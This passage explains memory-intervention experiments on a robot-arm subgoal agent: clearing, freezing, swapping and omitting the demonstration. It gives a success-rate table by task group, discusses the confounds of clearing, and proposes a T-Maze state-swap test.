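The most direct way to find out whether an agent uses its memory state is to change that state while the agent is acting. *MemJev* (Park, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) did this with a system that chooses subgoals for a robot arm, such as which cup to lift, which a separate policy without memory then carries out. The system attends directly to only the last eight camera frames, so any older information has to come from its recurrent state. It learned from questions with known answers about recorded demonstrations, so it didn't have to discover from reward what to remember.

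The researchers kept all the weights fixed and tested the system on 16 tasks with 50 episodes each. They tried four changes:

- clearing the state before every decision and rebuilding it from the last eight frames
- freezing the state once the robot starts to act, so that it holds only the demonstration video shown at the start of some tasks
- swapping in the state from another episode of the same task, taken at the corresponding point
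- leaving the demonstration video out of the state

The table gives the success rates in percent, overall and for each group of four tasks:

| Memory state | All tasks | Counting | Tracking hidden objects | Recalling what was shown | Imitating a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Cleared | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Frozen | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
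| Swapped | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| No demonstration | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |

The differences between tasks are more informative than the averages. In the counting tasks, the agent has no demonstration video and must keep track of what it has done. Freezing the state ruined its performance on these tasks, while leaving out the demonstration made no difference. In the imitation tasks, leaving out the demonstration ruined performance and freezing the state made no difference. A general disruption of the network wouldn't produce this pattern.

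Still, clearing a memory can make an agent look more dependent on it than it is, because the agent never learned to work without its older history. When Park and colleagues trained a system without recurrent memory from the start, it succeeded in 38.2% of episodes, compared with 26.8% for the cleared agent. So the memory's contribution accounts for 19 of the 31 points lost by clearing, and the remaining 11 or so were probably lost because the agent was in a situation it wasn't trained for.

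Swapping avoids part of this problem because the new state comes from a real episode, but that episode may require the same decision. In the counting tasks, a state from the corresponding point of another episode probably contains roughly the right count, which may be why swapping did less damage there than freezing. For hidden objects, the drop after swapping was only 4.5 points on 200 episodes, which could be due to chance.

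In a T-Maze, one can test whether the memory state controls the turn by swapping it between two agents with the same weights. One agent sees a north sign and the other a south sign, and they exchange their complete memory states after walking down the corridor, just before the junction. If the memory state controls the turn, both agents should turn the wrong way. If they still turn correctly, the cue must be reaching them by another route, such as a leak or their position. As a control, swapping the states of two agents that saw the same sign should change nothing. Clearing the state is less conclusive, because an agent without its memory will get about half of its turns right by guessing and may also fail to reach the junction.
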